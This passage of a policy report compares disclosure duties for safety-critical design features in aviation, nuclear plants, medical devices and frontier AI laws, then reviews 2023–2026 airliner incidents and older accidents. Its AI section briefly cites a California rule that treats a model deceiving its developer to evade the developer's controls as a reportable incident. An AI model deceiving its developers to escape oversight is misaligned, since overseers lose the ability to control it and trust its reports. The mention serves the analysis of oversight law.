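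The FAA must make sure that the flight manual and the crew's operating manual describe every system in the first group and explain what to do if it operates incorrectly. This rule does not mention the second group. An autothrottle that stays in HOLD changes nothing by itself, so the law might require Boeing to explain it to the FAA but not in the manuals.

A company that knowingly breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. Boeing's 2021 settlement was more than 2,500 times that maximum. The FAA must consider how long the company knew the information without disclosing it when it sets the amount. If a pilot acting for a manufacturer knowingly makes a false statement about any of the five subjects, the FAA must revoke that pilot's airline transport pilot certificate.

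The Act also requires a company modifying an existing design to give the FAA, at the start, a single document listing all the new and changed systems it knows of at that point. Except in routine cases, the FAA may not delegate its findings on a critical feature until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond. For MCAS, that check would have included Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds.

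### From the statute to the rules

The Act leaves the form and timing of disclosure to the FAA, which did not propose a rule until January 2024. The proposal, *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2024), would require a company applying to certify an aircraft to submit the information within a year of applying or six months before its requested certification date, whichever came first. A company with a certified aircraft would have 90 days after the rule took effect to submit anything "known and not previously submitted".

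The FAA meanwhile relied on temporary notices. The first, *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2023), expired after a year, and the FAA took almost four months to replace it. The second expired on 17 March 2026, a week before the FAA issued the third. In the third, the FAA still described its rule as unfinished and stated that the notice did not have the force of law. More than five years after the Act, manufacturers had a statutory list of subjects to report on, but only advice about how to do so.

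Under the advice, a manufacturer should report a design change once it is "more likely than not" to go into the aircraft, along with anything that might affect an assumption behind the certification or the FAA's decisions about what to delegate. By that standard, Boeing would have had to report the expansion of MCAS in March 2016. It would also have had to report that a test pilot took more than ten seconds to react, because it had assumed four seconds. The broken AOA DISAGREE alert is a harder case, because the alert controlled nothing and Boeing considered it unnecessary for safety.

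### The safety assessment rule of 2024

*System Safety Assessments* (2024), an FAA rule in force since 26 September 2024, changed the analysis behind these disclosures. A catastrophic condition must be extremely improbable, and no single failure may cause it. The ban on single failures applies only to conditions that the company has classified as catastrophic. Boeing had not classified an MCAS failure that way, so the ban alone would not have forced it to connect MCAS to a second sensor.

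The main addition concerns *latent failures*, which nobody detects when they happen, such as a backup pump seizing. Manufacturers must eliminate the significant ones where practical and otherwise shorten the time they can go unnoticed. In some cases where a latent failure would leave the aircraft one more failure away from catastrophe, the chance that the latent failure has already happened must not exceed 1 in 1,000. A part that fails once in 100,000 flight hours would then need a check about every 100 hours.

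Such checks do not find hidden features. Inspecting a correctly installed computer would not have revealed that MCAS could activate repeatedly.

The FAA first proposed a rule that "the applicant must provide information" to crews about unsafe conditions. Transport Canada warned that companies might take this to mean documents or training, so the final rule requires the aircraft and its systems, rather than a manual, to give the crew the information in time to act on it.

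### Reactors: defects and changes

Part 21 of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) regulations has required companies to report defects since 1977. The current rule normally gives a company that builds, owns or supplies a nuclear plant 60 days to evaluate a suspected defect. Once a director or responsible officer learns of a defect that could create a substantial safety hazard, the company has two days to notify the NRC and 30 days to report in writing. A supplier that cannot judge the danger itself must tell its customers within five working days so that they can evaluate it.

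The NRC issued the first version of Part 21 in June 1977, five months before Kelly wrote his memo at B&W about the operators at Davis-Besse. His warning still did not reach Three Mile Island. Part of the difficulty is what counts as a defect. Under Part 21, a defect is usually a departure from the technical requirements in the purchase documents, and a pressurizer that fills up while the core loses water may meet all of them. The current text also covers any circumstance involving an important component that could contribute to a plant exceeding a safety limit, but somebody still has to recognise the circumstance.

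Under another rule, Section 50.59, the owner of a licensed plant may change it without the NRC's approval only if the change meets eight criteria. For example, the change must not make possible a type of accident that nobody has evaluated, or a malfunction with a result that nobody has evaluated. Owners must send the NRC summaries of the changes they made without approval at least every two years.

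Section 50.59 makes engineers compare each change with the original analysis. Aviation had nothing quite like this rule when Boeing strengthened MCAS, and such a comparison would also have helped the Ariane 5 team. But engineers who cannot imagine a new behaviour will honestly conclude that the change does not create one.

### Medical devices: known bugs and inherited code

FDA guidance from June 2023, *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions*, lists what manufacturers should send the agency before they sell a device containing software. The list includes a hazard analysis, the software's requirements and architecture, test results, and the known bugs left in the product, with the reason for accepting each one. The FDA expects more documentation if a software flaw could pose a probable risk of death or serious injury, and manufacturers must judge that risk before counting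 any protective measures. The guidance is not legally binding, but a company that doesn't follow it has to satisfy the agency some other way.

The medical device standard IEC 62304 also covers reused code. It uses the term "software of unknown provenance" for general-purpose software not written for medical devices and for older software without adequate development records. The Therac-20 routines that AECL reused would probably belong to the second kind. The manufacturer has to specify what it needs such software to do and, for all but the least risky software, review any published list of its faults. These requirements would not have exposed the error in the Therac-20 code, because nobody had yet connected the blown fuses with the program.

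Since 2023, US law has required makers of medical devices that can connect to the internet to give the FDA a list of their software components. If a component turns out to be faulty, the list shows which devices contain it.

After a device goes on sale, its manufacturer must report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions within 30 days, or within five working days if it has to act urgently to protect the public. The manufacturer must report even if nothing broke, because inadequate design, poor labelling and user mistakes all count as possible causes. Congress extended reporting to hospitals in 1990, which removed one of the reasons the Therac-25 clinics had not learned about one another's accidents.

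### Artificial intelligence

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has the broadest documentation rules. Developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run critical infrastructure, must prepare a technical file on the design, training data and tests, which authorities can demand to see. Developers must also give businesses that use the system instructions stating its purpose, its accuracy in tests and any known or foreseeable circumstances in which it could endanger people.

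These high-risk duties do not apply yet. Under the AI Act, they were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for most uses, and from 2 August 2027 for AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate, such as lifts. An amendment moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

The rules for general-purpose models, which other companies build into their own products, have applied since August 2025. Developers must give those companies enough information to understand what a model can and cannot do, and keep more detailed documentation for the EU's AI Office. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more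 than 10²⁵ calculations.

California and New York set the threshold ten times higher. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework. Any company training a model above the threshold must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

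New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers must report incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has happened or learning facts that reasonably suggest it, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). If somebody is in imminent danger, the company must also alert the police or another authority within 24 hours. A first violation can cost $1 million and later ones $3 million. Members of the public can also report suspected incidents.

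The New York law also requires companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework, register with the state and send it regular summaries, currently quarterly, of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The state opened its registration portal in November 2026. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that the attorney general set up an enforcement team a week later. A similar Illinois law takes effect in 2027 and adds independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

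| Rule | Who must tell whom | What | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aircraft law of 2020 | Manufacturer tells the FAA | Five kinds of safety-critical information, and discoveries that would alter them | Within a year of applying or six months before the requested certification date, if the FAA adopts its proposal |
| FAA defect reports | Manufacturer tells the FAA | Listed failures, malfunctions and defects | 24 hours, or the next business day |
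| NRC Part 21 | Plant owner, builder or supplier tells the NRC | Defects that could create a substantial safety hazard | Two days after a responsible officer learns of them |
| NRC Section 50.59 | Plant owner tells the NRC | Changes that could have new kinds of consequences | Before making them |
| FDA software guidance | Device maker tells the FDA | Hazard analysis, tests and known bugs | Before sale |
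| FDA incident reports | Device maker tells the FDA | Deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions | 30 days, or five working days if urgent |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Developer tells business users, and authorities on request | Purpose, tested accuracy and foreseeable dangers | Before sale, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developer tells companies building on the model, and the AI Office on request | Capabilities and limitations | Since August 2025 |
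| California SB 53 | Frontier AI developer tells the state | Critical safety incidents | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier AI developer tells the state | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours, from January 2027 |

### What must a developer disclose about behaviour it has not discovered?

A duty to report what a company knows does not cover design features the company is unaware of. The FAA's proposal would require makers of certified aircraft to submit only "known" information, and the 2020 Act punishes only knowing violations. New York's law goes a little further by counting facts that reasonably suggest an incident, but someone still has to notice them.

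A duty to disclose can even discourage research, because an extra simulator session may reveal something the company has to report. The Act reduces this problem by requiring manufacturers to set up confidential channels for employees to report hazards, which makes an engineer's concern less likely to be left in an email. It also requires them to run a safety management system, a formal process for finding and controlling hazards. The FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024) made these systems compulsory for many more aviation companies. A company that finds a hazard must notify the other businesses it works with that could help to address it.

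Although the Act uses the word "known", its first two kinds of information may let an outside engineer see a hazard that the manufacturer missed, because the manufacturer has to describe the system whether or not it considers the system dangerous. An FAA specialist who read that MCAS could move the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees and then do so again might have asked what would happen if nobody corrected the first movement. This works only if the description is enough to predict the behaviour. It often is for a control law of a few lines, but a description of an AI model's training data and size is little help in predicting what the model will do with a particular request.

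The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to analyse "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" and to test against measures they have defined in advance. Tests can reveal problems that the company must then report, so duties to test and duties to disclose reinforce each other. But tests defined in advance tend to cover only the problems their designers had in mind. Ariane 5 passed its required tests because none of them combined the real navigation software with the new trajectory.

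Stating limits of use is the only form of disclosure that does not require designers to have found the feature. Before Chernobyl, the RBMK's designers could truthfully have told operators that nobody had measured the void coefficient below half power, and a ban on running in that range would have kept the crew out of it. US reactor licences bind operators to limits of this kind. The EU's AI Act similarly requires businesses to follow the developer's instructions when they use a high-risk system. Limits do not help when a feature acts within the permitted range, as in Tyler, where the operator was correcting a typing mistake.

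Monitoring after release can catch what earlier checks missed, and the EU's AI Act will require it for high-risk systems. The US aircraft certification act of 2020 provides for pilots and airlines to report back to manufacturers, so that the manufacturers can check their assumptions about crews. Such reporting can reveal problems quickly in a large fleet, but only if people recognise what they are seeing. Users of the Therac-20 radiation therapy machine saw its fuses blow without realising that a software fault was the cause.

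The EU's revised product liability directive covers software, including AI, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person does not have to prove that the maker knew of a defect or was careless. If the maker refuses to produce evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court will presume that the product was defective. The maker can escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. Proving that the maker itself did not know about the defect is not enough. The directive gives companies a financial reason to look for hidden features, but compensation comes only after someone has been hurt.

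### Cost, secrecy and long manuals

Manufacturers object to the cost of these rules. When the FAA proposed a 1-in-1,000 limit on all significant latent failures, the avionics company Garmin called it potentially burdensome because it would apply even when several more failures would have to occur before anything dangerous happened. The FAA moved the general limit from the rule into guidance. AI developers face different deadlines and audit rules in each state, although revenue and computing thresholds exempt small companies from most of them.

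The FAA expects its proposed disclosure requirement to add "minimal" cost, because the proposal largely matches existing practice and certificate holders would submit only information they already have. This is a good answer to the objection about cost, but it also means the rule would require little new investigation. Duties to test and monitor cost more because they produce new information.

Trade secrets are a more serious difficulty, because a company that spends years developing a control system has reason to fear that rivals will read its disclosures. Most of these laws therefore send details to a regulator and release less to the public. The U.S. Code bars the FAA from publishing the employee safety reports that manufacturers pass on under the 2020 Act. California lets AI developers black out trade secrets in published documents if they explain the nature of the omission and keep the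 full version for five years. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that states exchange confidential AI reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

Confidentiality protects the company, but the regulator must then tell operators what they need to know, which the NRC failed to do before Three Mile Island. A rule can let a company withhold its source code and still require it to disclose the conditions under which the system takes control from the operator.

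The third objection is that a manual containing everything would be too long for anyone to use. Sarter and Woods found that pilots already struggle to apply what they have learned. The 2020 Act addresses this by requiring manual entries only for systems that act without a command. The EU's AI Act requires instructions to be "concise, complete, correct and clear", though a complete account of a complicated system is rarely concise. For the most urgent hazards, a timely cockpit alert is more useful than written instructions, provided that it works. The AOA DISAGREE alert did not work on most MAX aircraft.

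## 2023–2026: aircraft features that came to light after the 737 MAX reforms

Congress passed the 2020 Act so that nobody would again learn about a system like MCAS from a crash. Since 2023, at least four more features of Boeing and Airbus airliners have surprised pilots, and a fifth may have surprised airlines. None of the five killed anyone. The manufacturer apparently knew of the feature all along in two cases, but in the other three nobody seems to have foreseen the behaviour until a crew encountered it in flight.

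### A cockpit door that opened as designed

In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX, and the cabin suddenly lost pressure. The cockpit door flew open and hit the lavatory door, which jammed. A flight attendant got the cockpit door shut on the third try. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, told reporters that Boeing had designed the cockpit door to open in a rapid decompression. The aviation magazine Airways reported that nobody in the crew had known this.

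The panel came off because of a manufacturing mistake, but the door's behaviour was a design feature, and probably a sensible one. If the cabin loses its air before the cockpit does, the air left in the cockpit pushes on the door between them. A pressure difference of a tenth of an atmosphere on a door of 1.5 square metres produces a force of about 15,000 newtons, roughly the weight of a 1.5-tonne car. Opening the door lets the air out before it can damage the wall.

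Pilots who do not know this may waste time wondering whether the door's opening is a separate emergency. A sentence or two in a manual would have prepared the Alaska crew. Airways reported that Boeing would need to update the information it gives airlines.

The NTSB also reportedly warned in 2024 that some airlines might not know that their 737s had certain rudder actuators, devices that help move the rudder. If so, those airlines could not have acted on a warning about the actuators, whereas the Alaska crew at least knew that the door existed and could have asked how it behaved.

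### Oil smoke from the 737 MAX's engines

CFM International, a joint venture between GE Aerospace and Safran, makes the LEAP-1B engines that power every 737 MAX. If a bird breaks a fan blade, the unbalanced fan can shake the engine violently. A *load reduction device* then separates the fan's rotor from the rest of the engine to keep the vibration from damaging the surrounding structure, according to Aviation Week's *NTSB Urges Swift Action, More Awareness On CFM Leap Safety System*.

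The device did this on two Southwest Airlines flights in 2023, but it also dislodged tubes that carried oil to the engine's sump. Oil entered the compressor upstream of the ports that supply air to the cockpit and cabin, and the heat turned it into smoke, according to AirlineGeeks' *NTSB Warns of Smoke Risk on Boeing 737 MAX*. More than a quart of oil can escape this way.

The first flight left Havana on 5 March 2023, and fog filled the passenger cabin. The NTSB's *Develop Realistic Scenario-Based Simulated Training for Smoke in the Cockpit Events* (2026) describes the second, which left New Orleans on 20 December. At about 1,000 feet the captain saw a bird, and the pilots felt a thump and violent shaking. They estimated that white smoke filled the cockpit within about five seconds. The first officer could not clearly see the captain, who thought he might have to fly using only the display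 mounted in front of his windscreen. Both pilots put on oxygen masks and continued the checklist for severe engine damage. The smoke began to clear when the first officer pulled the engine's fire switch, as the checklist directed.

The crew had started the engine checklist before the smoke appeared, so they were already close to the step that stopped it. According to an EASA bulletin (2025), Boeing later told pilots to do the engine checklist first whenever engine trouble and smoke appear together. Both flights landed safely. The captain, who also checked other pilots' flying, told investigators that the event would have been "extremely challenging" at night or in bad weather.

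CFM and Boeing knew about the device, and the NTSB treated the smoke as an unintended effect. No published evidence shows that anyone predicted the smoke before the Havana flight. But that flight was a precursor, and Boeing had published no bulletin about it when the New Orleans crew took off more than nine months later. Boeing published one in February 2024, Reuters reported.

Southwest did not have to report the New Orleans incident to the NTSB. Airlines must immediately report in-flight fires and engine failures that throw debris out anywhere except through the exhaust, but oil smoke does not fall into either category. The NTSB opened its investigation only after the FAA told it about the incident in November 2024, eleven months after the flight.

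By then the FAA's own staff disagreed about what to do. One team wanted new takeoff procedures for every 737 MAX until the manufacturers had a permanent fix. Reuters described these as closing off the airflow from one or both engines. Another team, which had the final say, replied that the change would give pilots more work and could create new dangers. That objection was reasonable, since the procedure would change every takeoff to guard against a rare event. In November 2024 the FAA's review board decided that no immediate action was needed. Accident investigators inside the agency complained that its risk assessment relied too much on human judgement, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Government watchdog urges FAA to address Boeing Max engine issue*.

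In June 2025, the NTSB issued *Mitigations Concerning Load Reduction Device Activation in CFM International LEAP-1B Engines*, with one urgent recommendation that the FAA make sure airlines told pilots about the smoke and about Boeing's changes to the manuals. Investigators had spoken to several 737 pilots and learned that some might still not fully know about the two incidents, more than a year after Boeing's bulletin. The NTSB also asked regulators to examine related engines on the Airbus A320neo and the Chinese C919.

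Boeing and CFM are developing software that would automatically close the valve between the engine and the air supply, probably faster than a pilot could. In June 2025 they expected it in the first quarter of 2026. An April 2026 audit by the US Transportation Department's inspector general, *FAA Followed Its Policy When Responding to Fume Events*, gave a later schedule. Hoodline's *Feds Rip FAA Over 737 Max Engine Smoke Scare in Cockpits* (2026) reports that the audit's schedule had engine approval in the second quarter of 2026, aircraft approval in the third, and installation across the fleet by mid-2028. On that schedule, some aircraft would still lack the fix more than five years after Havana. The FAA plans to make the software compulsory once it is certified.

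Until then, safety depends on pilots knowing what to do. According to FOD News, the auditors found that airlines did not consistently tell newly hired pilots about the risk and that 737 MAX simulators could imitate the vibration but not the smoke. An instructor who includes smoke in a training session announces that the cockpit is filling with it, according to the NTSB's 2026 report. The FAA agreed to the inspector general's recommendations, which include guidance on simulating poor visibility.

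### The Airbus A320 and software L104

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down by itself while cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the movement after four or five seconds. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, according to the preliminary account reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025), an independent archive. The crew diverted to Tampa.

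JetBlue's technical staff traced the movement to one of the aircraft's elevator and aileron computers, or ELACs, which move control surfaces on the tail and wings. The airline replaced the computer, tested the system and found no further faults, according to the maintenance report quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*. Replacing the unit would fix a broken computer, but a new one running the same software would have the same weakness.

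On 28 November Airbus told airlines that its investigation had found a vulnerability in ELAC B computers running software version L104, "in case of exposure to solar flares". In the worst case, the elevator could move without a command and overstress the aircraft's structure. The same day, European and US regulators ordered airlines to return to the previous version, L103+, before the next flight. The European order allowed up to three flights without passengers to reach a maintenance site.

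The order affected about 6,000 aircraft, roughly half of the A320 family. Airbus acted on a link to the JetBlue incident that TRT World's *Airbus races to restore fleet after record recall over software flaw* called "possible but unproven". Mechanics carried a data loader into each cockpit and uploaded the old software through a cable. Airlines at first struggled to tell which aircraft needed the work, because the alert listed no serial numbers and Airbus lacked a complete, current record of each jet's software. Within days, fewer than 100 aircraft still needed modification, according to Airbus figures in FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*.

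Investigators have been more cautious than Airbus about the cause. The NTSB's preliminary report, published in January 2026, describes the ELAC software design as a "possible contributing factor", based on Airbus's assessment, and does not mention radiation. The BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue* notes that the pitch-down probably happened while control was switching from one ELAC to another. This does not establish the cause, because a radiation fault might have led to the switch or been unrelated to it. In April 2026, EASA's *Notification of a Proposal to issue an Airworthiness Directive* (2026) proposed letting airlines install later approved versions as well as L103+, and also called the ELAC malfunction only a possible factor.

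Dewi Daniels, a software engineer who helped write the main standard for airborne software, has suggested how an update could make an aircraft sensitive to radiation. In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, Daniels (2026) explains that a single high-energy particle can flip one bit in a computer's memory or processor. Aircraft designers guard against this mainly by having several computers take a majority vote, because a particle will corrupt only one of them.

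Software can add a second layer of protection. On the Airbus A380's landing gear, Daniels's team stored three copies of each critical value, one of them with every bit inverted. If the copies disagreed, the program restored the damaged one from the other two.

Daniels suspects that L104 introduced a function that the other computers did not check, and that the software protected its data too weakly. He calls this a guess, and neither Airbus nor the NTSB has confirmed it. If he is right, the bit flip was random, but the failure to tolerate it was a design error shared by every aircraft with L104. Ordinary ground tests would seldom include a bit flip.

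No public evidence shows that Airbus knew of the weakness before the incident. Three passengers are suing JetBlue, Airbus and Thales, which made the computers. They allege that JetBlue already knew about problems with the computers, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*. Their lawyers point out that the French investigators did not name solar radiation as a likely cause.

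### The 737 MAX's flight management software

The vertical navigation (VNAV) function in the 737's flight management computer keeps the aircraft at the planned altitude at each point along its route. In versions 14 and 14.1 of the software, VNAV can in rare cases disengage after an abandoned landing if the crew flew a precision approach on autopilot and then changed the programmed route. The autopilot keeps working in a simpler mode, but the pilots must carry out extra steps on their next approach, according to CBS News' *FAA investigates software glitch in some Boeing 737 Max jets*.

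The Canadian airline WestJet first encountered the fault, in November 2024. Boeing reviewed it and decided in February 2025 that it was not a safety issue. In 2026, further information from airlines led Boeing to convene a formal safety review board. Boeing told all 737 operators about the fault in August 2026, 21 months after the first report. At that point it expected to have a software fix in 2028.

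The FAA (2026) certified the MAX 7, a smaller model that uses version 14, on 3 August without the findings of Boeing's review board, which Boeing sent to the agency in September. The 2020 Act covers autopilot modes and how crews see them, but the duty to report hazards would have depended partly on how Boeing graded the fault, and Boeing had graded it as harmless.

The FAA then delayed its approval of the larger MAX 10 while its review board met. On 2 October the board concluded that the fault was not a safety concern, reasoning that the crew never loses control of the aircraft and that the cockpit indications make clear what has happened. The decision, reported in Ryan's *FAA Clears 737 MAX Software Issue* (2026), removed an obstacle to certifying the MAX 10. According to Asianet Newsable's *Boeing 737 MAX Software Glitch Does Not Pose In-Flight Safety Issue*, Boeing is to tell airlines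 how to recognise and respond to the fault, and the FAA is to send US airlines and foreign regulators a bulletin drawing attention to that advice.

The FAA's reasoning is fair if the crew has time to look at the display, but an abandoned landing is among the busiest moments of a flight. An airline source asked CBS News, "How busy do you want your crew to be?" On Asiana 214, none of the three pilots noticed that the autothrottle had changed mode.

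Southwest, United, American and Alaska said that none of the 737 MAXs they had in service used the affected software, and Southwest and United refused to accept new aircraft with it. Aviation Week's *Boeing Rolling Back 737 Software To Keep MAX Deliveries Flowing* reports that Boeing went back to an earlier version to keep deliveries going. The VNAV fault was only one reason airlines avoided the newer software. *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing's latest 737 Max software versions* (Ostrower, 2026) reports that US airlines had avoided it for years because of its many glitches.

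### Is reporting working?

| Feature | Who knew before it came to light | First known event | When airlines or crews were told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cockpit door | Boeing | January 2024 | Days later, in an NTSB briefing |
| Rudder actuators | Boeing, presumably; some airlines reportedly may not have | Not established | 2024, reportedly by the NTSB |
| Engine oil smoke | Apparently nobody | March 2023 | February 2024, about 11 months later |
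| A320 software L104 | Apparently nobody | October 2025 | November 2025, 29 days later |
| 737 MAX VNAV fault | Apparently nobody | November 2024 | August 2026, 21 months later |

Somebody knew about the door feature and, if the warning was right, the actuator feature, but did not pass the information on. In the last three cases, nobody had foreseen the behaviour, but after the first event somebody did know about it, and the question became how quickly others would find out.

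The A320 recall is the best evidence that reporting now works. A drop of 100 feet led to changes across thousands of aircraft within a month. Industry executives told TRT World that the 737 MAX crisis had changed how manufacturers respond, and the chief executive of Airbus apologised publicly. But Airbus also had unusually strong reasons to act quickly, because the worst case was a structural failure in flight and mechanics could remove the danger from most aircraft by loading older software. Boeing and CFM had no older version to go back to for the engine smoke.

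Boeing did not need to wait for new software to tell crews that VNAV might drop out and what to do next. It can point out that the FAA eventually agreed with it about VNAV. It could also argue that airlines already receive more notices than pilots can absorb, so a manufacturer has to leave out the harmless ones. These arguments justify the low priority of the software correction better than they justify 21 months without a notice to all operators.

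Senator Tammy Duckworth took the opposite view in 2024, when she asked the FAA to review Boeing's "disturbing pattern of failing to disclose critical safety information" about the MAX to pilots, according to her office's *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA's Boeing Oversight Failures*. The door and the slow warning about engine smoke support her view. The later VNAV case supports it only in part, because Boeing received and assessed WestJet's report. A count of cases can't settle the matter, since a rise in reported features could come from better reporting or from more features to report.

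The evidence suggests that airlines' reports reach manufacturers and regulators more reliably than warnings reach pilots. In all three cases that began in flight, the manufacturer learned of the event and worked on a remedy. Boeing changed its manuals in 2024 to cover the engine smoke, but in June 2025 the NTSB still found that some pilots might not know what caused it.

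## Who knew of the hazard before each accident

In most of the accidents from Three Mile Island to the 737 MAX, someone understood the dangerous behaviour beforehand, but the operators usually did not. The last column below is a judgement, because nobody can test what would have happened with a better-informed crew.

| Accident | The fact that mattered | Who held it, and since when | Where it stopped | Would passing it on have been enough? |
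|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | The pressurizer can fill while the core runs short of water | The Davis-Besse crew from September 1977; engineers at B&W and the TVA and an NRC official by early 1978 | B&W and the NRC, which did not tell the other plants | Probably, because the core would have survived if the crew had left the pumps on |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | The shutdown rods could at first speed up the chain reaction | Two Soviet institutes by the end of 1983; plant managers from 1984 | The managers, who did not tell the control room | Only with stricter limits on withdrawing rods, because the reactor would still have been unstable at low power |
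| Therac-25, 1986–1987 | The software contained two errors | Apparently nobody until patients were hurt | AECL did not pass on news of earlier injuries | Nobody could have passed on the errors, but news of the injuries might have led hospitals to stop using the machine |
| Ariane 5, 1996 | A number in the alignment software would pass its limit on the new trajectory | Some engineers knew the limit and others the trajectory | Separate project documents | Yes, if one person had compared the two |
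| Air France 447, 2009 | The stall warning stops below a measured 60 knots | Airbus's designers, since they wrote the rule | It seems never to have reached the crew's training | Doubtful, because the crew had already flown through 54 seconds of continuous warning |
| Fukushima Unit 1, 2011 | Losing power would close the condenser's valves | The plant's designers, since they chose the circuit | Emergency procedures, which did not cover a loss of all power | No, but the crew would have looked for other cooling sooner |
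| Asiana 214, 2013 | The autothrottle would not add power in HOLD | Boeing from the start; certifiers who flew the similar 787 from 2011 | Boeing's training materials, which did not make it clear | Probably, though a pilot watching the airspeed would not have needed it |
| Lion Air 610, 2018 | MCAS could push the nose down again and again because of one faulty sensor | Some Boeing engineers by June 2016 | Boeing, which left MCAS out of the manual | Possibly |
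| Ethiopian 302, 2019 | The same | Airlines from November 2018 | It reached the airlines | No |

People at B&W knew the crucial fact about their design more than a year before the accident, and people at the Soviet institutes and Boeing knew the crucial facts about theirs more than two years before. That was plenty of time to write to a control room or add a page to a manual. But the last column shows that a warning would have prevented fewer of these accidents than one might expect.

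### Information scattered between groups

The British sociologist Barry Turner explained in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) how organisations overlook what some of their own members know. He studied 11 years of British inquiry reports and concluded that disasters develop during a long *incubation period*. An organisation starts by taking precautions based on shared beliefs about its hazards. Events that conflict with those beliefs accumulate unnoticed until one more event sets off the disaster and forces people to revise their beliefs.

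*Barry Turner*, a retrospective on Turner's work, gives his reasons why people miss the events that lead up to accidents. They may hold rigid assumptions, concentrate on a problem that hides a bigger one, or disregard complaints from outsiders. Information also gets lost in complicated situations, precautions go out of date, and people are reluctant to fear the worst.

B&W's training department had a rigid assumption about leaks and kept it after the Davis-Besse incident. At Boeing, different people knew different things about MCAS, so they could all lack the complete information without anyone concealing anything.

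Turner also thought that organisations coordinate partly by getting decision-makers to agree that "they will all neglect the same kinds of consideration". The Ariane 5 partners did this almost literally when they agreed to leave the new trajectory out of the navigation unit's specification.

In a passage quoted by the blog Leadership Reverie (2022), he wrote that in most cases "some forewarning is available potentially, and some avoiding action is possible notionally". The words "potentially" and "notionally" qualify the claim, so it does not imply that every disaster is easy to prevent. A warning may exist in a filing cabinet without anyone having a practical way to find it.

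### Three kinds of surprise

In *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, Aven (2015) divides surprising extreme events into those unknown to everyone, those unknown to the risk analysts but known to others, and those the analysts know about but judge too improbable to matter. These types roughly match the three ways a design feature stays hidden.

A hazard can be known to some people and unknown to others. The crew at Chernobyl did not know the effect of the RBMK's control rods, but the reactor's design institute had measured it and dismissed it. Boeing's engineers knew things about MCAS that the FAA's specialists did not, but the engineers had judged repeated activations harmless. In both cases, an inquiry that treats everyone involved as one group will get a misleading answer about who knew.

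Aven calls all three types black swans. Haugen and Vinnem (2015), in *Perspectives on risk and the unforeseen*, would reserve the term for events unknown to everyone, because they think the wider use leads to poor risk management. Their objection to the name is reasonable. In AIChE's *Moving Beyond Black Swan Excuse*, the engineering professor Paté-Cornell complains that people in government and industry use such terms too freely after a disaster to excuse poor planning. A company could, for example, use the label to excuse an accident that its own engineer had warned about in a memo. Aven's division is still useful, because each type needs a different remedy.

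### The Comet: a test that strengthened the specimen

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, is close to a case in which nobody knew of the hazard. One broke up near Elba on 10 January 1954, killing 35 people, and another near Naples on 8 April, killing 21. Investigators traced the Elba accident to metal fatigue, in which repeated loads gradually crack a metal, and thought it also explained the Naples one. Pressurising the Comet's cabin put a load on it during every flight.

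De Havilland tested the Comet's cabin at twice its working pressure, although the rules required only one and a third times. The company believed that a cabin that survived this test would not fail from fatigue in normal service. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) found that the regulator and other experts had shared this belief. In 1953 the company also pressurised a test section 16,000 times before it cracked at a window corner, which was more than the 10,000 flights it expected a Comet to make. The aircraft lost near Elba had made 1,290 flights and the one lost near Naples had made 900.

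The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* attributes the discrepancy between the fatigue test and service to using the same test section for the double-pressure test and the fatigue test. Stress concentrates at the corners of squarish windows, and the double-pressure test had permanently altered the metal there, making it more resistant to fatigue. Comets in service never received this treatment, so the fatigue test overstated their cabins' resistance to fatigue.

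De Havilland's chief structural engineer, R. H. T. Harper, told the inquiry he had known that the earlier loading might lengthen the specimen's life, but had thought 16,000 cycles left a sufficient margin. With a target of 10,000 flights, that margin allowed for the test overstating the aircraft's life by a factor of 1.6. The specimen lasted 12 times as long as the Elba aircraft and almost 18 times as long as the Naples one. The inquiry considered his reasoning sound for its time.

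Metal fatigue was well known before the Comet accidents. Time's *The Fate of Yoke Peter* reported that the Crown's lawyer opened the inquiry by citing *No Highway*, a Nevil Shute novel in which a scientist predicts that an airliner will crash because of fatigue. But nobody seems to have known that a Comet's cabin might last only about a thousand flights, so no disclosure rule could have revealed this.

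### Aloha 243 and the epistemic accident

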